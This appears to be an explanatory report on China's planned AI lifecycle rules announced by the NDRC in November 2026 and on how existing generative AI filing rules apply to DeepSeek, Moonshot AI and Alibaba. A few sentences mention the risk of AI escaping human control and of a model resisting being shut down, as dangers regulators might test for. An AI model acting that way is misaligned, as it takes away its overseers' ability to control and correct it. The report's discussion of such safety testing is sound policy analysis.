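# How the AI rules planned by China's NDRC in November 2026 would apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba

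## What the NDRC announced and which companies it is expected to cover

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministries and regulators govern it through technical standards and separate rules, the best known being the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures). On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government body that draws up China's economic plans, told a press conference that the country would speed up work on a national AI law. He also announced plans for safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. These lifecycle rules do not exist yet, and the official gave no draft text, starting date or list of companies.

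Press coverage named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba as the companies the rules are expected to cover. These Chinese developers' models compete with those of the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies publish the trained parameters of many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The announcement leaves a good deal open, so how much the planned rules would affect their work depends partly on which agencies write the details.

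### The statement of 3 November

The speaker was Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of the NDRC's department of innovation and high-technology development. The briefing was part of a series on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, and Wang was answering a question about how China would balance AI development with safety. Zhou (周, 2026) quoted the answer at length in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Caixin (财新网) quoted the central passage in almost identical words in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), so the Chinese wording is fairly reliable.

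Wang set out four lines of work, the first of which includes the legal commitments. The government would take stock of China's experience in governing AI and speed up "basic and comprehensive" legislation, meaning the comprehensive AI law, a single national statute that China is preparing but has not passed. Wang described the planned system as "four beams and eight pillars", a stock metaphor from timber building for the main frame that supports everything else.

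He also promised faster work on more specific legislation alongside the statute. Part of it would deal with "common factors" such as data, computing power and algorithms, which AI developers need whatever their product. Another part would regulate key application scenarios, which he did not list. He ended the same sentence by saying the government will "establish" the lifecycle rules.

These instruments would bind a company in different ways. A statute comes from the national legislature and outranks the rest. Ministries issue departmental rules, which are also binding but rank below laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. A national standard is a technical document that is either mandatory (prefixed GB) or recommended (GB/T), and a recommended standard binds a company only where a rule or a regulator relies on it. Wang did not say whether the lifecycle standards would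 be mandatory or recommended. The difference matters to the three companies because a mandatory standard would operate much like a legal requirement from the day it took effect, while a recommended one could remain a benchmark until a regulator asked for proof of compliance.

Because AI changes quickly, Wang added, the government would assess periodically how the rules were working and adjust provisions that no longer fit.

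The second area of work he described was supervision. He promised reasonable transition periods for new requirements, predictable enforcement criteria, and compliance guidance for particular industries, with assessment, consulting and certification services meant to lower the cost of complying. The NDRC would also support regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules, and would set procedures for entering and leaving them.

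The passage that bears most directly on companies is in the third line, on shared responsibility. Wang said the government would push developers and operators to take risk management more seriously, disclose safety risks promptly, and report security incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Companies are to "disclose" (*pilu*) risks, which doesn't specify who must be told, but to "report upwards" (*shangbao*) incidents and vulnerabilities, which implies that the information goes to an authority. Wang didn't name the authority, set a deadline, or say how serious an incident or vulnerability must be before a company has to report it. He also said that government departments would coordinate better and promote mutual recognition of each other's regulatory results. This might let a company avoid repeating similar tests for several agencies, although he gave no example.

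The fourth line was about AI's effects on society. Wang promised to monitor more closely the risk that AI displaces workers, and to adapt the social security system to changes in employment. He also listed algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private information and emotional dependence on AI, and called for technical means of tracing misuse to its source.

In another answer about safety that day, Wang said that several AI security incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped to handle an international emergency, according to Caiwen (财闻) in *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026). He did not identify the model or the emergency. He argued that countries should therefore work together on safety standards and on notifying one another of vulnerabilities.

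A deputy department head's answer at a press conference creates no legal duty, but it carries some weight as a signal because it repeats a position that officials had taken several times that year. Wang had told a Shanghai government briefing that China would speed up AI legislation and keep AI under human control, according to remarks that the Anshan steel services association (鞍山市钢铁服务业协会) reproduced in July in *国家发改委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). The November answer mostly added detail about how regulators would treat companies, covering transition periods, sandbox procedures and incident reporting.

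### "Securing" data, computing power and algorithms

Wang said the planned legislation would *baozhang* data, computing power and algorithms, and *guifan* key applications. *Guifan* means to regulate or bring into line with a norm. *Baozhang* means to secure, safeguard or guarantee, and Chinese officials use it both for protecting something from harm and for making sure people have enough of it. Wang used both senses elsewhere in his answer, the first when he spoke of protecting people's rights and interests and the second in the ordinary Chinese term for social security.

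Legislation that guarantees a supply of data and computing power could help model developers, for instance by opening public datasets or directing computing capacity to them. If it instead safeguards those inputs against misuse, it would more likely add rules on where training data comes from or who may use a given data centre.

Press reports interpreted the ambiguity differently. Phoenix (凤凰网), in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), quoted Wang as saying the government would "support the development" of data, computing power and algorithms. That wording does not match the text in Zhou or Caixin. Phoenix also has "core" factors instead of "common" ones, and it credits the "safety valve" image in its headline to American media. Most likely, Phoenix translated the quotation back into Chinese from an English report. In AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a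 machine-written English digest of news reports, the planned laws only "cover" these resources, which an English reader would naturally take to mean regulation.

The context favours the reading about supply. In the five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, the title of the chapter on these inputs translates as strengthening the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. On 3 November, Wang also spoke about "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and talked of coordinating the supply of computing power, models and data so that industries could adopt AI more easily, according to Yicai (第一财经) in *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). A few words after the disputed verb, he used *guifan*, a verb for restriction, for applications, so he could have used it for the inputs if he had meant to restrict them. None of this rules out new duties,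 since a law that guarantees access to data usually has to settle who may use it and on what conditions. But the sentence gives little support for reading it as an announcement of controls on computing power.

Wang said the government would push developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials use the verb he used, *tuidong*, for encouragement as well as pressure. Phoenix reported that developers and operators "need to" disclose these things, which is firmer than what Wang said. He did not announce a binding duty, though one may well follow, since companies seldom report all their own failures voluntarily.

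A larger gap concerns the purpose of the rules. AiSeek repeats a description of the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI that escapes human control. In his answer as Zhou printed it, Wang lists the risks of misuse, discrimination, dependence and lost jobs but does not mention loss of control. His July remark about human control and his November remarks on security incidents come closer. The lifecycle standards could include tests for dangerous behaviour, but for now commentators only expect this.

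### The lifecycle phrase in the five-year plan

The idea of governing AI across its life cycle predates the November press conference. In March 2026 the government submitted the draft five-year plan to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post article, described a passage in the draft on a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI" that would include safety monitoring and emergency response. In the same part of the draft, the government called for new standards and ethical guidelines, and for a clearer division of rights and responsibilities among AI developers, operators and users.

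Wang's announcement therefore carries out a task already set by the plan, and it combines two items that were listed side by side in March. The draft applied the lifecycle phrase to a system of risk management, while Wang applied it to the standards and ethical guidelines. The change in wording is small, but a management system involves continuous monitoring and response, whereas a standard sets in advance what a developer must do or show. The NDRC still plans to do the former as well. ITHome (IT之家) reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) that its spokesman Jiang Yi promised a system for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response on 31 July. The two approaches will probably run together.

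Neither Wang nor the reported passage of the draft plan divides the life cycle into stages. Wang came closest when he said that safety should run through research and development, application and governance. "Full life cycle" can reasonably be read as the usual sequence of gathering training data, securing computing power, training a model, testing it, releasing it and running a public service. That reading matches the English phrase "development to deployment", but it is an inference. The statement also leaves unclear whether the rules would still apply to a model after its developer has published the weights and other people have begun to run it, which matters for companies that release their models openly.

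### The NDRC's powers, and those of other agencies

The NDRC's considerable power is mainly over plans, projects and money. It drafts the five-year plans and coordinates other ministries in carrying them out. In August 2025, one of its officials told journalists that China would avoid "disorderly competition" in AI and that development should follow local advantages and resources (Fortune, 2025). The warning echoed President Xi Jinping's caution against excessive investment by local governments. On 31 July 2026, the commission pledged to reduce waste in building computing infrastructure while advancing AI legislation, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). At the November briefing, another NDRC official said that the commission and other departments had chosen a first batch of 136 large application projects, in which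 companies can test whether new technologies and business models work.

The commission can also help make binding rules. It was one of the seven agencies that issued the Interim Measures, and in late 2025 it issued rules for online platforms with the market and internet regulators, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's bulletin. Only the legislature can pass the comprehensive AI law, and the commission is not the only body preparing it. The vice justice minister, Wu Zeng, promised to speed up AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). The Justice Ministry acts as the State Council's legal affairs arm.

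The regulator that chatbot companies deal with most often is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content and generative AI services. The CAC and its local offices run the filing procedure (*bei'an*), in which providers submit their models or algorithms. They also write rules for particular kinds of product. Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) describes a December 2025 draft that would require providers of human-like AI to tell users that they are dealing with a machine when they log in, and again every two hours. Enforcement is partly local, and Bird & Bird notes a special campaign by the CAC's Shanghai office aimed at generative AI companies.

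The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and much of its standard-setting. At an August 2026 press conference that included its vice minister Xin Guobin, the ministry said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards so far, as Yan (闫, 2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*. Xin said several cities were trying out ethics reviews of AI. Standards and ethics reviews both overlap with what Wang announced, so MIIT could plausibly write at least part of the lifecycle rules.

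Standards on cybersecurity come from a separate national committee, TC260, which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. Its safety standard for generative AI lists Alibaba's cloud computing subsidiary among the drafters, along with universities and state research bodies. Alibaba may therefore help write standards that it would later have to meet.

This division of labour makes it unlikely that the NDRC will write and enforce the lifecycle rules alone. More probably, it will coordinate while the CAC, MIIT and the standards committees produce the technical content. If so, existing practice gives some indication of what a lifecycle standard would add. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, discussed the testing that the law requires before release and called the obligations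 of OpenAI and Alibaba "quite different". California's AI law makes companies plan for a system that escapes control or causes mass deaths, while the Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection. On that account, a Chinese safety standard directed at severe accidents would add much more to Alibaba's duties than one that repeated the existing content tests.

### Who named the three companies

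Wang did not. Zhou's account of his answer mentions no AI company at all, and neither does Caixin's shorter one.

The company names come from press reports. Phoenix, without attributing the description to anyone, said the new system would cover Chinese companies "from DeepSeek and Moonshot to Alibaba" that are competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. AiSeek's digest also lists these three as competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, but adds that they are examples, not a complete list. The shared comparison suggests a common source, most likely Bloomberg, since both outlets refer to its coverage. However, neither credits Bloomberg with the list itself.

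It is reasonable to predict that the rules will cover these three companies, because Wang spoke of "developers and operators" and each of the three both develops models and operates services built on them. The same words would also cover many other companies, including Zhipu, which The Star mentions beside Alibaba and DeepSeek as already heavily regulated. There is no sign that the NDRC intends special treatment for the three, though rules based on a model's size or its number of users could still affect them unequally.

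The NDRC itself has named two of the companies, but favourably. At the press conference on 31 July, Jiang Yi praised the progress of Chinese AI in the first half of 2026 and gave DeepSeek and Moonshot as examples of domestic companies that had released open models with around a trillion parameters. (Parameters are the numerical values a model acquires in training, and their number is a rough measure of its size.) According to ITHome, he also said that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. ITHome's report does not mention Alibaba in this connection. Jiang also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The commission evidently regards these companies as national achievements, which is a reason to doubt that it wants rules that would slow them down severely.

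### DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up in 2023. It became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, and it routinely publishes the weights of its main models. Its chatbot is free. DeepSeek earns money by charging other businesses for access to its models through a programming interface, based on the amount of text processed. Its technical report on an earlier model, V3, describes training on 2,048 Nvidia chips. High-Flyer and DeepSeek have built their own computing clusters.

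Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up also founded in 2023, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. In July 2025 it published the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It sells Kimi subscriptions and, like DeepSeek, charges software developers for access to its models. Alibaba is one of its investors.

Alibaba is much larger than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, with major businesses in online shopping and cloud computing. Its Qwen family includes many open models of different sizes, though the company has kept some of the most capable versions closed. According to Phoenix, users had downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 derivative models from them. Open models bring in little money directly, but they can draw customers to Alibaba's cloud, where the company rents out computing power and sells access to its models. Alibaba also owns data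 centres, and its subsidiary T-Head designs chips.

The table below shows which stages each company handles itself. The entries on chips and computing capacity are as of the end of 2025.

| Stage | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | No chip announced | No chip announced | Yes, through T-Head |
| Computing capacity | Own clusters, with its parent fund | Mainly outside providers | Own data centres, also rented to others |
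| Preparing data, training and testing models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing weights | Main models | Main recent models | Many Qwen models, not all |
| Running services for the public | Chatbot and developer access | Chatbot and developer access | Chatbot, developer access and cloud hosting |

Alibaba is involved at every stage, sometimes in more than one role. A rule on computing power could apply to it because it designs chips, owns data centres and rents computing capacity to other developers. The same rule would affect Moonshot mostly indirectly, through the price and terms of the capacity it rents. The effect on DeepSeek would be somewhere between the two.

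The companies have more in common at the other end of the life cycle. Once any of them has published a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer see or stop what they do with it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions one argument that Chinese developers make for accepting this: security teams can inspect an open model, modify it and use it for defence. Wang spoke favourably of the practice in July, when he talked of open and closed models flourishing together and of spreading the benefits of open technology abroad. A lifecycle rule that held developers responsible for every later use of a published model would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

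## The generative AI rules already in force

Three sets of departmental rules already apply to the chatbots that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba run in China. The CAC and other agencies issued them between December 2021 and July 2023. Each new set left the earlier ones in force, so a company must follow all three. The rules already include versions of some measures Wang described in November, such as risk assessment and reports to the authorities, but they control a model much less before its developer offers it to the public.

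### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The oldest set of rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and governs recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide what an app shows each user. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) cover programs that personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or assign work. They also cover algorithms that generate content, although they predate ChatGPT by nine months.

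Companies must review their algorithms regularly, explain to users the basic principles behind them and let users turn off personalised recommendations. They may not use a customer's buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. Alibaba has more to do to comply with these provisions than DeepSeek or Moonshot, because its shopping sites depend on recommendations.

The 2022 rules also introduced filing for algorithms. Services must file if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", official terms for the ability to sway public debate or bring people together to act. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the company must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment of the algorithm. The authorities then have 30 working days to accept a complete file and publish a number for it. On paper, a company launches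 first and files afterwards. If it doesn't file, it receives a warning and a deadline. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (very roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars), a trivial sum for Alibaba.

The rules on deep synthesis followed on 10 January 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) define deep synthesis to include question-and-answer dialogue, so they cover chatbots as well as deepfakes. (The text is in AGORA, an American database of AI laws and policies.) Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, and review both what users type and what the system produces. They must also keep logs and report illegal material.

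These rules distinguish the provider of a service from its "technical supporter", a company that supplies the technology behind someone else's service. Both have to file, and all three companies can fall into either group. Baidu, the Chinese search company, filed its ERNIE model twice, as a provider for its public app and as a technical supporter for its business products, according to *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

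App stores help to enforce the system, because the 2023 rules require them to check an app's security assessment and filing. In July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling their developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China (Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan [解石坡, 赵攀], *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). For a company that reaches its customers mainly through a phone app, removal from the stores would do far more damage than the fine.

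### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and are the first Chinese rules written specifically for generative AI. The official Chinese text lists Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, among the signatories, so the commission already shares formal responsibility for the system that its lifecycle rules would extend.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, define a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide a service, including through a programming interface. DeepSeek is therefore a provider when someone types a question into its chatbot or when another business pays for access to its model. If that business runs a public app on the model, it is a provider too. Both companies can then owe duties for the same answer, and the Interim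 Measures do not divide those duties between them. The five-year plan calls for a clearer split of responsibilities between developers and operators, which would fill this gap.

Some duties concern how the company built its model. It must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If people label the data by hand, the company must give the labelers clear rules, train them and spot-check their work. Recommended standards add numerical thresholds for the data.

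Most of the other duties apply once the provider offers the service. The provider is legally responsible for what its chatbot writes as the "producer" of that content, much as a publisher is responsible for an article. It must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent the system from producing content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to overturn the socialist system. It must also take steps against discrimination, keep users' inputs confidential, collect no unnecessary personal information and guard against minors becoming dependent on the service. It must give users a way to complain and respond within a published time.

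When a provider finds illegal content, it has to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law with its service, it must restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report this too. The three companies therefore already have a duty to report to the authorities, but it concerns illegal content and illegal use, whereas Wang talked about security incidents and vulnerabilities, which can arise even when no user has done anything wrong.

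During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithm works. So officials can already examine how a model was developed, but only at a company that provides a service.

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own, and the penalties depend largely on other statutes. If the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law sets a punishment, that punishment applies. Otherwise, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a grave violation can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. Alibaba therefore risks a much heavier fine if its chatbot leaks personal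 information than if it files an algorithm late.

### Taking a chatbot through filing

Under the Interim Measures, services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. The text refers companies to the 2022 algorithm rules for the filing, which suggests the same simple registration after launch. In practice, the CAC created a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI. Chinese lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise between April and June 2024 called this a "dual registration system". A company normally completed the algorithm filing first, which was largely a formality, and then a "large model" filing, in which officials tested the product.

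The city of Guangzhou has published instructions for both, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Beijing and Zhejiang, where the three companies have their headquarters, may differ in the details, but the main steps for a new public chatbot are these:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and obtains the filing form.
2. It evaluates the model internally and prepares its documents. They include a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
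3. It creates test accounts for the officials. Some run with its additional content filters and some without, so that testers can see what the model produces on its own.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If it is dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
5. The provincial office passes a successful application to the national CAC, which conducts its own document review and technical evaluation. If the chatbot passes, it receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to begin the filing again.

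The Guangzhou instructions show that Guangdong's provincial office runs its own tests. In 2024, the lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices did this or only forwarded the paperwork. Some had also heard that the CAC hired outside agencies to do the testing, but they could not name any. Officials have not published what they test for, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern.

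A company assesses itself against either a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 or the recommended national standard on the same subject, which took effect in November 2025. Jia Kai (贾开), a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noted in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that the 2024 document is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside evaluators use it. Few companies would ignore it, though, because a chatbot needs the regulator's approval and the regulator has the document as a reference for judging it. The lifecycle standards could gain practical force in the same way, even if the government labels them recommended.

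Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many firms merely have to register their assessments with the local CAC office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The procedure in Guangzhou fits Sheehan's description better, because officials there can send a model back for changes and the company receives no number until they approve it. A company can always adjust its model and try again, so there may be no final refusal, but doing so could delay a start-up by months.

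The legal basis is less settled than the practice. Under Chinese administrative law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through a departmental rule, and the Interim Measures leave permits to laws and administrative regulations. Liu Tianlong (刘田龙, 2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, found that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and that this hampers the system. The comprehensive AI law could resolve the problem by stating whether any models need approval before release.

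### What a filing number allows, and what happens when the model changes

With a filing number, the company can offer its chatbot to the public and meet the app stores' requirements. It must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. The approval does not protect the company from later punishment, and the lawyers in 2024 said the CAC stayed in contact with companies after launch, much as it supervises social media platforms.

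A business that builds a public app by calling a filed model only has to register with the local CAC office, and in Guangzhou it does not have to submit a security assessment report. This helps DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba sell access to their models, because their customers avoid the longest part of the procedure. The registration route covers apps that call the model "through a programming interface or other means". It is less clear whether "other means" includes a business downloading open weights, retraining them and running the result itself, since officials would not have tested the retrained model.

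Each filing covers a particular service, and the company that files may not be the one that developed the underlying model. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Alibaba said its Qwen model would supply some of those features to users in China, according to Beijing News (新京报) in *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (2026). Apple Intelligence needed its own filing even though Qwen already powered services that Alibaba had filed. People in the industry told the newspaper that a feature may not yet be available to users even after the filing is complete.

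The rules are vaguest about new versions of a model. Under the 2022 rules, a company has ten working days to update its filing when the filed information changes, and the Interim Measures adopt the same procedure. Neither defines how much a model must change before this applies. A new version might behave differently while keeping the same name, purpose and type of algorithm. The deep synthesis rules require a fresh security assessment for new products, applications and functions that could influence public opinion. That would cover a chatbot that gained the ability to make videos, but may not cover one that only became better at reasoning. Under the 2024 technical document, providers should repeat their own assessment after an important update, but the document does not require them to file again.

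Official figures suggest that formal changes to filings are rare. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026. With more than a thousand services filed, many more than one must have switched to a newer model in those two months. Companies may be dealing with their provincial offices informally, or treating most upgrades as too minor to file. The public record contains little evidence that officials re-examine each version. A lifecycle standard that defined a major update and required new tests would affect all three companies several times a year.

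### The register and the three companies

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had completed the simpler registration, by the CAC's count. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations have grown faster than filings. Local offices added 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 330 in all of 2025, so a growing number of companies are building on models that someone else has filed.

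DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were all on the CAC's national register by the end of 2024. Alibaba opened its chatbot, then called Tongyi Qianwen, to the public in September 2023, and Moonshot opened Kimi that November, each after completing its filing. The register generally identifies a service by its name, company, province and date. It does not reliably show which version of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model officials tested, and it contains no test results.

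It also omits every stalled application, because the CAC publishes only successful ones. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

On 9 November 2026, six days after Wang spoke, the CAC opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings and closed two older websites, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice does not merge the filing procedures, so a chatbot may still need more than one filing. The new website is at most a small step towards the coordination between departments that Wang promised.

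### What falls outside the Interim Measures

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The CAC's draft of April 2023 also covered research and development, but officials removed this after public consultation. *平衡与发展*, by Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (段志超, 蔡克蒙, 金今, 2023), says the removal greatly reduced the burden on developers. A lifecycle rule that applied from the start of development would partly reverse that change.

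| Activity | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot open to the public in mainland China | Yes |
| Programming interface open to the public in mainland China | Yes |
| Training and testing a model that no public service uses | No |
| Model that only the company's own staff use | No |
| Service offered only outside mainland China | No |
| Publishing weights for download | The text does not address it |

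The exemption for research is narrow. Once a company puts a model into a public chatbot, the duties on training data and labelling apply even to work it finished months earlier. DeepSeek could train an experimental model and keep it in the laboratory without filing anything, but if it expects to release the model, it has to choose data that complies with the Interim Measures. Other laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law, still apply during research.

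For DeepSeek, the exclusion covers mainly unreleased models and any use of them inside the company or its parent fund. The rules still apply to its chatbot, which serves users in China as well as abroad. Moonshot's unreleased models are also excluded. Moonshot has a separate platform for software developers abroad, and a model available only there would not need a Chinese filing.

Alibaba has the most activity outside the rules. It can use Qwen internally across its shopping and logistics businesses, and it sells cloud services from data centres in other countries. It is less clear whether the rules cover its products for corporate customers in China. A tool that only one client's employees use is arguably not a service to the public, but some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpreted "public" broadly enough to include certain business products. Alibaba would therefore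 be unwise to assume that everything it sells to companies is exempt.

These limits matter more as models become more capable. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, perhaps to write code or help train the next model. An accident or theft during that time could do serious harm, yet the CAC would have had no reason under the filing system to see the model. This is the clearest gap that lifecycle rules could close. The exemption for services offered abroad leaves another gap, because a Chinese model could cause harm abroad without passing a Chinese test.

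The Interim Measures regulate the service of generating content, so they are a poor fit for the publication of open weights, which gives users the means to generate content on their own. All three companies must still file because they also run public services.

### AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The law now has an article on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to promoting infrastructure such as training data and computing power. The state must also improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision.

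The article imposes no duty on DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. It lists what the government is to promote and supervise, and leaves the means to later rules. The list is close to Wang's. It treats data, computing power and algorithms as things the state supports or builds, which is further evidence that Wang meant supply when he promised to *baozhang* them. The lifecycle rules could cite the article as part of their legal basis, as the Interim Measures cite the older version of the law.

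The amended penalties have a more immediate effect. A company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. The Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for punishments, so the increase can affect a chatbot provider even though the Measures themselves have not changed.

### Whether the rules mostly police content

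Other rules cover the labelling of AI-generated material, chatbots that act as companions, and AI agents. China's system of AI rules had largely taken shape by April 2026, in the view of the lawyers Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (解石坡, 任正奇, 周浪西, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德).

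Critics accept that the rules are numerous but object that most of them police what AI systems say. The filing duty supports their view because it depends on whether a service could influence public opinion. A harmless chatbot that writes poems for the public may need a filing, while a model that can break into computer networks needs none as long as its developer keeps it in-house. The blocked keywords and test questions in the application also support the critics' view. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar judgement in its introduction to the draft national safety standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. CSET acknowledged some cybersecurity provisions but found that the main aim was to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

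However, CSET's examples of "content" include criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, but also pornography, bullying, defamation and copyright infringement, which many democracies regulate too. Several existing duties, such as the limits on collecting personal information and the ban on unfair pricing, protect users and shoppers and have little to do with censorship. Enforcement may still be weak. In its introduction to the finished standard, CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

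The objection is strongest for severe accidents. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack unaided or resist being shut down. The assessment standards may touch on some of these dangers, but the duty to file does not depend on them. In a sign of a wider approach, the CAC consulted again in July 2026 on a draft revision of the general regulation on internet services. The draft has a new section on AI that includes stronger responses to major safety risks, as Yicai reported in *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), but it too is about internet services.

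Even so, Bit Wise noted that a content-control system of this kind could become a powerful tool for governing the risks of the most advanced models. Provincial officials already get access to a chatbot before its launch, including accounts without the added filters, and can send it back for changes. To test for dangerous capabilities, the CAC would need testers with different skills, and the government would have to extend the duty to models that are not yet in public use. The new tests could then be added to an application that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba already know, though the larger change is that they might have to apply much earlier.

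## How the plan could become binding law

Officials would need clear legal authority to test models that a developer keeps in-house, and the NDRC's announcement does not provide it. Different bodies issue the legislation, standards and ethical guidelines that Wang promised. Some take months to issue and others take years, and the penalties for ignoring them also vary widely. The lifecycle standards could therefore arrive well before the comprehensive AI law.

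### Statutes, regulations, rules and standards

The National People's Congress or, more often, its Standing Committee passes statutes. The Standing Committee meets about every two months. A bill usually needs three readings, and the committee publishes drafts for comment during the process. The Personal Information Protection Law passed ten months after its first reading in October 2020, while the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 took 17 months. A statute can create a licence, set fines linked to turnover and override existing ministry rules.

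The State Council can issue administrative regulations without a vote in the legislature, and these regulations can create licences where no statute governs the matter. Issuing one can still take years. The CAC published a draft regulation on network data security in November 2021, and the State Council issued the final version in September 2024.

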